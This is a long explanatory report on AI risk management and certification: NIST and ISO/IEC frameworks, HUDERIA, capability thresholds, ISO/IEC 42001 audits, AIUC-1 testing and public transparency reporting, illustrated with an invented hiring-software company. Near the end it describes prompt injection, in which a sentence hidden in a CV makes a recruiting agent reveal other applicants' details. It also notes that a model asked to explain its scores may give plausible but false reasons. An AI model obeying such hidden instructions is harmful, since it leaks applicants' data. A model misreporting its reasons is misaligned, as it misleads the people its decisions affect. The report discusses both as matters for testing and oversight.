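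Companies often record the results in a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner and rating. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft that NIST released in October, explains how these registers can inform a view of risk across the whole organisation. The draft covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and other technology risks. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), it aims to express all these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them.

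This is useful for setting budgets, but it can hide harm to outsiders. In Larkmoor's register, wrongful rejections would appear as expected legal costs and lost customers. Most rejected applicants never learn why they failed, so few would sue. The figure could therefore be small even if the software had kept hundreds of people out of work.

### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

An impact assessment corrects for this by starting with the people affected. The international standard for these assessments is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). It contains guidance on how to carry out an assessment, when in a system's life to do so, and what to record. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it.

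The assessors first describe the system's purpose, data and models, and the places and languages in which it will operate. They then identify the people it affects directly and others with an interest in it. For each group they consider likely benefits and harms, including harms from failures and from misuse the organisation could reasonably foresee. Finally, they record measures to reduce the harms or increase the benefits. Under the standard, organisations should also decide in advance which uses are sensitive enough to need closer study, and who must approve the result.

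For Larkmoor, the people directly affected are applicants and the recruiters who use the ranking. Others with an interest include employers, trade unions and organisations for disabled people. Larkmoor might learn from disabled applicants that some of them write short answers because typing is slow or painful, and that the software gives short answers low scores. Its engineers would not find this by looking at average accuracy.

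### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA to support its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method itself is not binding, and both companies and public bodies can use it. The organisation's AI committee adopted the methodology in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA Methodology*. Member governments approved the methodology in February 2025 and a set of practical tools, the HUDERIA Model, in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

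HUDERIA has four main parts:

- Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) collects information about the system's purpose, design and setting, and identifies which rights it could affect. Assessors use the result to decide how much further work the system needs.
- Stakeholder engagement brings in people whom the system may affect, particularly those in a weak position, to test the assessors' assumptions.
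- The risk and impact assessment judges each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people affected, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely it is.
- The mitigation plan sets out how to avoid or reduce the harms and how people can obtain a remedy.

The organisation then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA* describes a Council of Europe example in which a hiring system is biased against a group, and the plan might involve adjusting the algorithm or adding human oversight.

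HUDERIA differs from ISO/IEC 42005 mainly in its starting point. ISO/IEC 42005 covers many kinds of benefits and harms, which an organisation may be tempted to trade against each other. HUDERIA starts from rights, so an applicant's right to equal treatment still applies even if the software saves recruiters time. HUDERIA also considers whether harm can be reversed, which matters in hiring because an employer can invite a rejected applicant to a later round only until the post is filled.

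Either assessment shows who could be harmed, how badly and how permanently, and these findings become the severity estimate in the risk assessment. Managers compare the estimate with their criteria, choose how to treat the risk and assess the changed system again. The weak point is the step from findings to decision, because a company can carry out a careful study, hear from every group, release the system unchanged and still follow the guidance as long as it records its reasons.

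### A worked example: 80 wrongful rejections

In an example with invented figures, Larkmoor tests its software on 20,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged to be qualified, 12,000 from group A and 8,000 from group B. The software wrongly rejects 6% of group A and 9% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B, before the fix | Group B, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 12,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
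| Share wrongly rejected | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Number wrongly rejected | 720 | 720 | 560 |
| Number at group A's rate | 720 | 480 | 480 |
| Excess over group A's rate | 0 | 240 | 80 |

Before the fix, each group has 720 wrongful rejections, so a report that gave only totals would not show the difference in their rates. At group A's rate, group B would have 8,000 × 6% = 480 wrongful rejections, 240 fewer than it does. Larkmoor's engineers then change how the software reads employment dates, which lowers group B's rate to 7% and leaves an excess of 80 wrongful rejections. This excess is the residual disparity, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

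The frameworks describe how to reach that decision but not what it should be. Under the AI RMF, Larkmoor evaluates the disparity, compares it with its own tolerance and documents any remaining risk. Under ISO/IEC 23894, it compares the result with its own criteria. ISO/IEC 42005 and HUDERIA would help it understand more fully what a lost job means to the 80 people, but neither sets a maximum number. If Larkmoor had set a limit of one percentage point between groups, the software would pass. A competitor with a limit of half a point would have to reject identical software, and both companies could correctly state that they follow the NIST framework. New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish ratios between groups, but it sets no pass mark either.

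The choice of comparison matters as much as the limit. In a footnote to the Generative AI Profile, NIST notes that people can disagree about when a disparity is a harm because they use different baselines. The profile concentrates on cases where people are worse off than they would be without any AI system. Suppose that recruiters working alone had wrongly rejected 10% of both groups. They would have turned away 800 qualified people in group B, more than the 720 rejected by the unfixed software. If the recruiters' rate had been 6%, the software would have wrongly rejected 240 more people in group B than they did. Larkmoor can't tell which is true unless its customers know how well their recruiters performed before using the software.

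A limit on the gap alone can also lead to a bad decision. Larkmoor could close the remaining gap by making the software worse for group A, at 7%, but 120 more people would lose a fair chance and nobody in group B would gain. Sensible criteria would therefore cover each group's error rate as well as the difference between them.

Another practical problem is that a finding of "no significant bias" may only mean that the test was too small. With 20,000 applicants, a gap of three percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But a smaller customer might test only 1,000 qualified applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The margin of error on the gap would then be about 3.4 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level, so the test could easily miss a gap of three points.

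Severity also depends on how many employers use the same software. The Generative AI Profile warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and so make the same mistakes. If five employers each wrongly rejected 9% of qualified applicants, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five would reject a given qualified applicant would be about six in a million. If all five used Larkmoor's software and it made the same error each time, the chance would be 9%. Each employer's assessment would look the same in both cases, so only Larkmoor or a regulator could see the difference.

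### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models use a different method for the gravest risks, based on capability thresholds. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as substantially helping a person with little training make a biological weapon. The developer tests for warning signs of that ability. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the developer must have stricter protections in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before continuing development.

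The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could create new ones. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic has linked its thresholds to safety levels with set protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

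Under this approach, a developer assesses how much the model adds to people's ability to build a biological weapon. It does not have to estimate how many people want to build one and how many of them would succeed, which is the hardest part of an ordinary risk assessment. One way to measure the model's effect is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

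It is then hard to decide what level of uplift is too much. The safe tasks that stand in for weapons work may also be easier or harder than the real work, and a small group of volunteers may differ from determined attackers. There is no settled method for such studies, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February on Special Publication 2400-801, its draft on evaluating uplift. Better methods would make results from different developers easier to compare, but each developer would still choose its own threshold and judge whether its model had reached it.

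### Criticisms of the frameworks

The most common complaint about the frameworks is that they do not set a level of acceptable risk. NIST's framework deliberately "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. NIST tells users to follow their industry's rules on risk tolerance where these exist, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. It also acknowledges that where nobody can specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use.

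Some companies defend the flexibility of letting developers and users of AI assess their own risks. The equipment maker Schneider Electric argued in a comment to the White House that this allows them to fit their methods to each use, according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026). PepsiCo credited the NIST framework with promoting "risk-based, flexible, and innovation-friendly" AI policies. The argument has merit, although these companies would have to obey any fixed limits and so have a reason to prefer flexibility. An error rate of 1% that is trivial in a music recommendation would be alarming in a system that controls a train's brakes, so a single limit for both would be useless for one of them.

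That is a good reason to leave numbers out of a general framework, but a weaker one for leaving them out of guidance for a single use. A profile for hiring could state how large a gap between groups should trigger a review, and let employers depart from that figure if they gave reasons. NIST's profiles would be a natural place for such figures, but neither the Generative AI Profile nor the critical-infrastructure concept note contains any. For now, the main benefit of the frameworks is that they make a company write down its tolerance. A customer or regulator who obtains the document can challenge it, but applicants usually can't, because the framework does not require Larkmoor to publish it.

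Another criticism is that scoring systems handle rare catastrophes badly. Many companies rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A catastrophe they consider very unlikely scores 1 × 5 = 5, while an occasional nuisance can score 3 × 2 = 6 and rank above it. Using real probabilities would fix this, but nobody knows them. An event that would harm a million people has an expected toll of 100 people a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, but 10,000 people a year if the chance is 1 in 100.

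Testing can't easily narrow the range. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, all resembling real use. Even that many tests would prove little about attacks by people who adapt to the safeguards.

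The NIST framework advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, or severe harm is occurring or imminent, until they can manage the risk. This rule does not require a risk score. However, it does not define "catastrophic" or specify how strong the evidence must be, so a developer that doubts the danger will not think the rule applies.

The Generative AI Profile also leaves out "speculative" risks from more advanced systems, covering only risks for which there was evidence in July 2024. On biological weapons, it cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine. Ten months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model needed stronger protection. This part of the profile quickly became outdated. Capability thresholds handle such changes better because developers can repeat the tests for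 each model.

AI agents raise similar doubts about more ordinary risks. Craig Schlenoff, who leads NIST's work on AI measurement and standards, calls governance methods designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents, and says no consensus standards for agents exist yet. A risk assessment depends on a description of what the system will do. Larkmoor can write that description for software that ranks CVs. If it added an agent that searched for candidates, wrote to them and booked interviews, the agent's steps would vary from case to case, and a list of risks drawn up before release would be out of date much sooner.

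## Management systems and their certification

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls how it develops, supplies or uses AI. Risk and impact assessments go out of date as AI systems change, so a management system requires the organisation to repeat them and act on the results. Certification bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for such management systems, and must follow a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in these audits.

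### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

*Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the published text of ISO/IEC 42001, contains its main requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Other management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, use the same clause numbers and titles. A company that already follows one of them can extend its reviews and internal audits to AI.

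| Clause | What the organisation must do | Part of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out its role for each AI system, whose requirements matter, and what the management system will cover | Plan |
| 5 Leadership | Issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Plan |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives; define how to assess and treat risks and assess impacts | Plan |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Do |
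| 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and treat the risks | Do |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews | Check |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Act |

The last column refers to plan-do-check-act, the usual model for management systems, in which the lessons from one round go into the plan for the next. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, runs a chatbot that answers customer support questions. It sets a target of no more than 3% wrong answers and checks a sample every month. After an update, the error rate rises to 5%. Larkmoor corrects the answers, finds that nobody tested the update on older questions, and adds that test to its release procedure. The standard requires this kind of response, but Larkmoor set the 3% target itself.

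Most of the AI-specific material in ISO/IEC 42001 is in clause 6. A risk assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation, and repeated assessments should give "consistent, valid and comparable results". Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk. Like the NIST framework, the standard leaves the organisation to set the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk.

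### Annex A and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that keeps a risk at its current level or changes it. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in an introduction for the association Women in CyberSecurity.

| Area | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
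| A.4 Resources | 5 | Record the data, tools and skills that a system needs |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Test before release; monitor in use; keep event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keep to a system's intended use |
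| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Check that suppliers' work fits the company's approach |

An organisation decides which controls it needs based on its own risks, then compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it has not missed any. It doesn't have to use all 38 controls in the annex, and it can add its own. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which also justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation may leave out a control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it.

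The organisation's role affects how far each control applies. Danny Manimbo and Joe Sigman of Schellman, a US certification body, write in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026) that nearly all the controls should apply to any organisation, but that a system's developers, providers and users may share responsibility for them. If Larkmoor bought a tool that writes up meetings, for instance, the vendor would document the model's design, and Larkmoor would check the vendor.

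The statement depends on the risk assessment, so a company that overlooked a risk can write a consistent statement that leaves that risk uncontrolled. The comparison with Annex A makes this less likely, because the company has to give a reason for each control it omits.

### One control, from policy to evidence

In one example of a control in use, the consultancy StackAware's AI policy requires staff to opt out, wherever possible, of letting outside companies train models on its data, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. StackAware enforces the rule by using a version of ChatGPT that switches off training on what users type. It recognised that OpenAI could train on the data anyway, and accepted that small remaining risk.

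Larkmoor could apply a similar control to its support chatbot, which runs on an outside developer's model. The trail from policy to evidence would have five steps:

1. The risk register records that the developer might train on customers' messages and that a later model might reveal them.
2. The AI policy forbids suppliers to train on customer data.
3. The statement of applicability includes the control on suppliers (A.10.3) and gives this risk as the reason.
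4. A written procedure tells the purchasing manager to put the ban in the contract, and an engineer to switch off training in the account settings and check the setting every quarter.
5. The records contain the signed contract and a dated note of each check.

An auditor would read these documents, interview the engineer and ask to see the settings page. If the engineer had made only two of the four checks that year, the auditor would record a failure, even if the setting had been correct all along. But if the developer ignored the setting and trained on the messages, the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. The standard notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

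### The certification cycle

A company that wants a certificate first tells a certification body what the certificate should cover and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The body then works out how long the audit will take. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, starts from the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle and adjusts the time for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on suppliers.

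The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and other documents to see whether the management system's design meets the standard and whether the company is ready for stage 2. If they find serious gaps, the certification body can postpone stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch people work and examine records to find out whether the company follows its own procedures.

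NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces most of the rules for these audits. For example, auditors must tell the client that their evidence comes from a sample and is therefore uncertain. Suppose Larkmoor made 120 changes to its certified systems in a year, and six lacked the required approval. An auditor who picked ten change records at random would have a 59% chance of seeing none of the six.

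A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its aims, as when a company has never carried out an internal audit. A minor one is a more limited lapse, such as a missed quarterly check. Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but for minor ones it only has to accept the company's plan to correct them. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. Auditors may not suggest solutions, and people who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

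The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance audit at least once in each of the first two years. This audit is usually shorter than the original, but it always covers complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. Auditors can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole management system again. The certification body must suspend the certificate if the client's system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the client refuses the audits.

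Yearly audits are infrequent for a product that changes every few weeks. Larkmoor could replace the language model behind its chatbot a week after the auditors left. It must tell the certification body about major changes to its management system, but a new model might not count as one. Until the next visit, the main safeguard would be Larkmoor's own duty to assess the new risks.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation in practice

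A general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, already covered bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI. Its main requirements concern the auditors' competence and independence:

- Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training.
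- The audit team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and understand impact assessment, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.
- The certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name.
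- The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it, and state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

One year of AI experience may be enough for an auditor to see that Larkmoor tested its software for bias, but not always enough to notice that the test was too small to detect it. The certification body can send a technical expert with the auditors, but only the auditors can make findings.

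A client may also refuse to show the auditors confidential material such as source code or raw data. The certification body must then decide whether it can still carry out an adequate audit. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place without access.

Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies in a similar way. NABCB has each applicant show where its manuals cover every clause, and its assessors record whether they agree. Assessors also accompany auditors to clients to watch them work. During its pilot programme, the British accreditation body UKAS observed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. BSI, a British certification body, was the first to obtain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). In the United States, ANAB applies ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule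 of its own.

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, approved its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001 while ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for such bodies, was still a draft. The Council later began moving that body to the published version. A customer who receives an older certificate might ask which version the auditors followed.

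Jose Costa, whose firm was the one Canada approved, warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited bodies. The warning is sound, although he has a commercial interest in it. Accreditation also has limits, because assessors watch only some of a certification body's audits.

### A scope of three systems out of 40

Every certificate has a scope, which describes the activities it covers. Suppose a company called Larkmoor runs 40 AI systems and certifies its management of three: the support chatbot, the meeting-notes tool and a program that sorts invoices. The certificate would not cover the hiring software that Larkmoor sells.

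| Systems | Number | People affected each year | In scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, meeting notes, invoices | 3 | 3,000 | Yes |
| Hiring software | 1 | 600,000 | No |
| Other internal systems | 36 | 2,000 | No |
| Total | 40 | 605,000 | |

The certificate covers 7.5% of Larkmoor's systems but only about 0.5% of the people its systems affect. The standard appears to permit this. It lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system, and a note explains that "organization" then means only the part inside them. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks "relevant to the AI system". An auditor could use that phrase to ask about the hiring software, but Larkmoor could reply that it refers only to the three systems in scope. The auditors would still have to look at connections between systems inside and outside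 the scope, for example if the chatbot and the hiring software shared a database.

Larkmoor might reasonably start with three simple systems to learn how an audit works, then apply to add the hiring software at a surveillance audit. But a narrow scope can mislead customers. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, warns that they might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai was writing about outside assessments of AI developers, which Schellman sells, but customers can easily misread a certificate in the same way.

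Larkmoor would break the certification rules if it put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the sales page for its hiring software, because a certified company may not imply that its certificate covers a product or anything outside its scope. The certification body must act on such claims and can withdraw the certificate. But it has to notice the claim first, and an employer comparing suppliers may see the sales page long before then.

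An employer can protect itself by asking Larkmoor for the certificate and reading the scope, which Manimbo and Sigman say should name the AI systems it covers. The employer can also ask the certification body, which normally has to confirm the certificate's status and scope on request. The employer would learn more from the statement of applicability, but Larkmoor does not have to publish it.

### What a certificate proves

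An accredited certificate is good evidence that, at the time of the audit, the company had a working management system for the activities in scope. Independent auditors have checked that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes, at least in the sample they saw.

Auditors examine whether a company's management system can help it meet its legal duties, but certification does not prove that the company obeys the law. According to NABCB's checklist, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but this did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A different standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that the act requires.

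The certificate also does not show that a system performs well. If Larkmoor extended its scope to the hiring software, the auditors would check that it had tested for bias, compared the results with its own limit, not one set by the auditors, and recorded the decision. If that limit were 10%, Larkmoor could have sold the unfixed version from the earlier example, which wrongly rejected 9% of group B's qualified applicants, and kept its certificate.

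Supporters of certification reply that no audit or test can prevent every failure, but that a repeatable process makes failures easier to trace and correct. Suppose an employer complains that Larkmoor's software has started rejecting people with career breaks. If Larkmoor keeps event logs, test results and a record of each release, it can find the update that caused the problem and list the affected applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to deal with the cause as well as the individual cases. A company without those records might resolve one employer's complaint and never learn that 20 others had the same problem.

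The reply is convincing for failures that somebody notices but much weaker for those that stay hidden, as most wrongful rejections do. A management system helps with hidden failures only if the company monitors the right thing, such as error rates for each group.

According to Sartoretto, Canada's pilot programme found that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria. Food safety and forestry already have such schemes. One for hiring software could partly remedy the problem by setting the limits that NIST's profiles leave out. Auditors could then check Larkmoor's results against limits it had not chosen.

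### Product certification and recurring tests

Product certification comes closer to what many buyers want to know, because the certifier examines a particular product or service against set criteria. These certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065. They can take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account to avoid repeating work, and a scheme can allow the company to put a mark on the product. AI products are difficult to certify mainly because they keep changing. If Larkmoor retrains its ranking model, the old test results may no longer apply.

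Under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, assessors review a company's controls once a year and test its agent at least once a quarter. The standard has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to a sales listing, Cabahu's *axigetik*. Its issuer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

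The tests imitate attacks and other difficult situations. Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1, lists tests for false answers, data leaks, unsafe tool use and "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AIUC helps the company close gaps and then runs the technical tests, before a separate firm carries out the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from giving such help to clients they will certify. The separate auditor reduces the conflict of interest, but AIUC also approves the auditors, so no outside accreditation body checks the scheme as a whole.

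| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Product certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | How an organisation manages AI within a chosen scope | A product or service, against set criteria | An agent's behaviour, and the controls around it |
| How often | Every year, with a full audit every three years | Depends on the scheme | Controls yearly; tests at least quarterly |
| Who checks the assessors | An accreditation body, if the certificate is accredited | An accreditation body, if the certificate is accredited | AIUC |
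| Main weakness | No minimum level of performance | A later version may behave differently | One company writes the rules and runs the tests |

Established audit organisations have begun to offer AIUC-1 alongside their older services. BSI advertises it in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute, AICPA, has announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls. These offerings may make AIUC-1 more familiar to buyers, but they do not show whether its tests are hard enough. Companies also choose which of their agents to submit, so a buyer has to check the scope here too.

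Quarterly tests are still infrequent for agents that are updated often. If Larkmoor updated a recruiting agent every week, the agent would go through about 13 versions between tests. The tests could show whether a sentence hidden in a CV can make the agent reveal other applicants' details. Larkmoor would still have to compare the agent's decisions across groups to find out whether it invites fewer qualified people from group B to interviews.

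## Transparency: documentation and public reporting

In AI guidance, "transparency" covers four activities: telling people that they are dealing with AI, explaining a particular decision, documenting a system for customers and regulators, and reporting publicly on how a company manages AI. Each has its own audience, and a company can do one well while neglecting the others. Certification doesn't make up for missing public reporting, because auditors see a company's test results and risk register but the public usually sees only the certificate.

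| Activity | Content | Readers | Main standards and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | AI is in use, or AI made this image, recording or text | Users and the public | Legal notice rules; watermarks; Content Credentials |
| Explanation | Why a system produced an output, and what part it played in a decision | The person affected; staff who use the system | IEEE 7001; ISO/IEC TS 6254 |
| Documentation | Purpose, data, test results, limits, instructions | Customers and regulators | ISO/IEC 12792; model and system cards |
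| Public reporting | How a company assesses and manages risk | Anyone | Hiroshima reporting framework |

### Telling people that AI is involved

Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a chatbot must design it so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Employers who use high-risk AI to help make decisions about people must tell those people. New York City's hiring law requires employers to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool. Customers of Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, could meet most of these requirements with a short paragraph in each job advertisement. Applicants would learn from it that software will score their CVs, but not how well it does so.

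A notice that AI made an image, recording or text can be embedded in the content or attached to it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that matching software can detect. Content Credentials, a specification from an industry coalition called C2PA, defines a digitally signed record that is attached to a file and lists the tool that made it and any later edits. A screenshot does not include the signed record, and heavy editing can destroy a watermark. Many AI tools add neither, so a file without them may still be AI-generated.

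### Explaining a decision

IEEE 7001, the standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency from level 0 to level 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with examples of how the system should behave. At level 3, the system can explain what it has just done when a user asks, and at level 4 it can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The people who build or buy the system choose the level. A buyer could write "level 3 for users" into a contract and test for it.

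ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes methods for producing explanations. The AI Act provides for a right to an explanation. For example, a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system could ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores above 65 on Larkmoor's software, and an applicant scores 58. Telling her "Our software considers skills and experience" would be true, but it would not help her contest the score. If the employer told her that she lost 12 points for a three-year gap in employment, she could reply that she had been on parental leave and would have scored 70 without the deduction.

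The explanation also has to be correct. If Larkmoor asks its language model to explain each score, the model may give plausible reasons that had little to do with the result. It is safer to remove the gap from the CV, run the software again and see whether the score changes.

### Documentation for customers and regulators

Most documentation of AI models follows the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and other researchers, mainly at Google, proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document on what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups and where it should not be used. Datasheets are similar documents for training data. A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other software around the model. Developers of the most advanced models now publish system cards that are far longer than the model cards first proposed and include results from tests for dangerous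 abilities.

Companies choose their own headings for these documents, so two cards can be hard to compare. ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, lists the information that someone might need about an AI system at four levels: the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The list gives companies shared names for what they disclose but does not specify which items they must publish.

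For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires separate documents for customers and authorities, whereas a system card tends to address both together. Customers receive instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Authorities can demand a much more detailed technical file. Larkmoor has to write both documents, and it depends on the developer of its language model for part of the content. If that developer's system card reports hundreds of test results but none on reading CVs, Larkmoor has to run that test itself.

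### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Cards describe a model or a product, while the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code, covers the whole company. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

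The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

| Theme | What organisations describe |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How they find, test for and rate risks |
| Risk management and information security | How they deal with weaknesses, attacks and privacy failures |
| Transparency reporting | What they publish about a system's abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, and what happens when something goes wrong |
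| Content authentication and provenance | How people can tell that content comes from AI |
| Research and investment | What they spend effort on to make AI safer |
| Human and global interests | How they try to spread the benefits of AI |

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, declare that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for acting contrary to its report, but somebody else would have to discover this.

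The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, they included reports from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese telecommunications and electronics companies, and a Korean preparatory school. A twentieth followed in May. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed these 20 for the OECD. Five more arrived between October and December, so the first round ended with 25. Some later OECD pages say the analysis covers all 25, but it was published on 25 September, before the last five arrived.

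### Findings from the first round

According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary of the analysis, companies with consumer products published model cards or system cards, while suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. A contract can give the customer more detail than a public card, but it doesn't inform people outside the deal. For example, a rejected applicant would learn nothing from a contract between Larkmoor and an employer.

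Most organisations told users about AI through their policies or product design. Few used watermarks, signatures or content credentials, and most of the larger firms that did were still piloting them. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent, particularly among business suppliers, as the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* also reported.

Several participants said that writing a report had been useful in itself, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who did what. A company could also get this benefit from an internal document.

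Bogen, Kerry and colleagues made the most detailed outside study of the first round, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the whole field, and the true share of AI professionals who know the framework is probably lower. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services.

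The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined roles or took another approach. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change or delete after submitting the report.

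The content also lacked detail in places. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues found that large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and referred to their own published policies instead.

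Some of this was due to the questionnaire's wording. Many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer with a general statement that it did. The study recommended separate questions for developers and deployers, a mix of fixed and open answers, more numbers, and a clear statement of which parts an independent auditor had checked.

### Version 2.0

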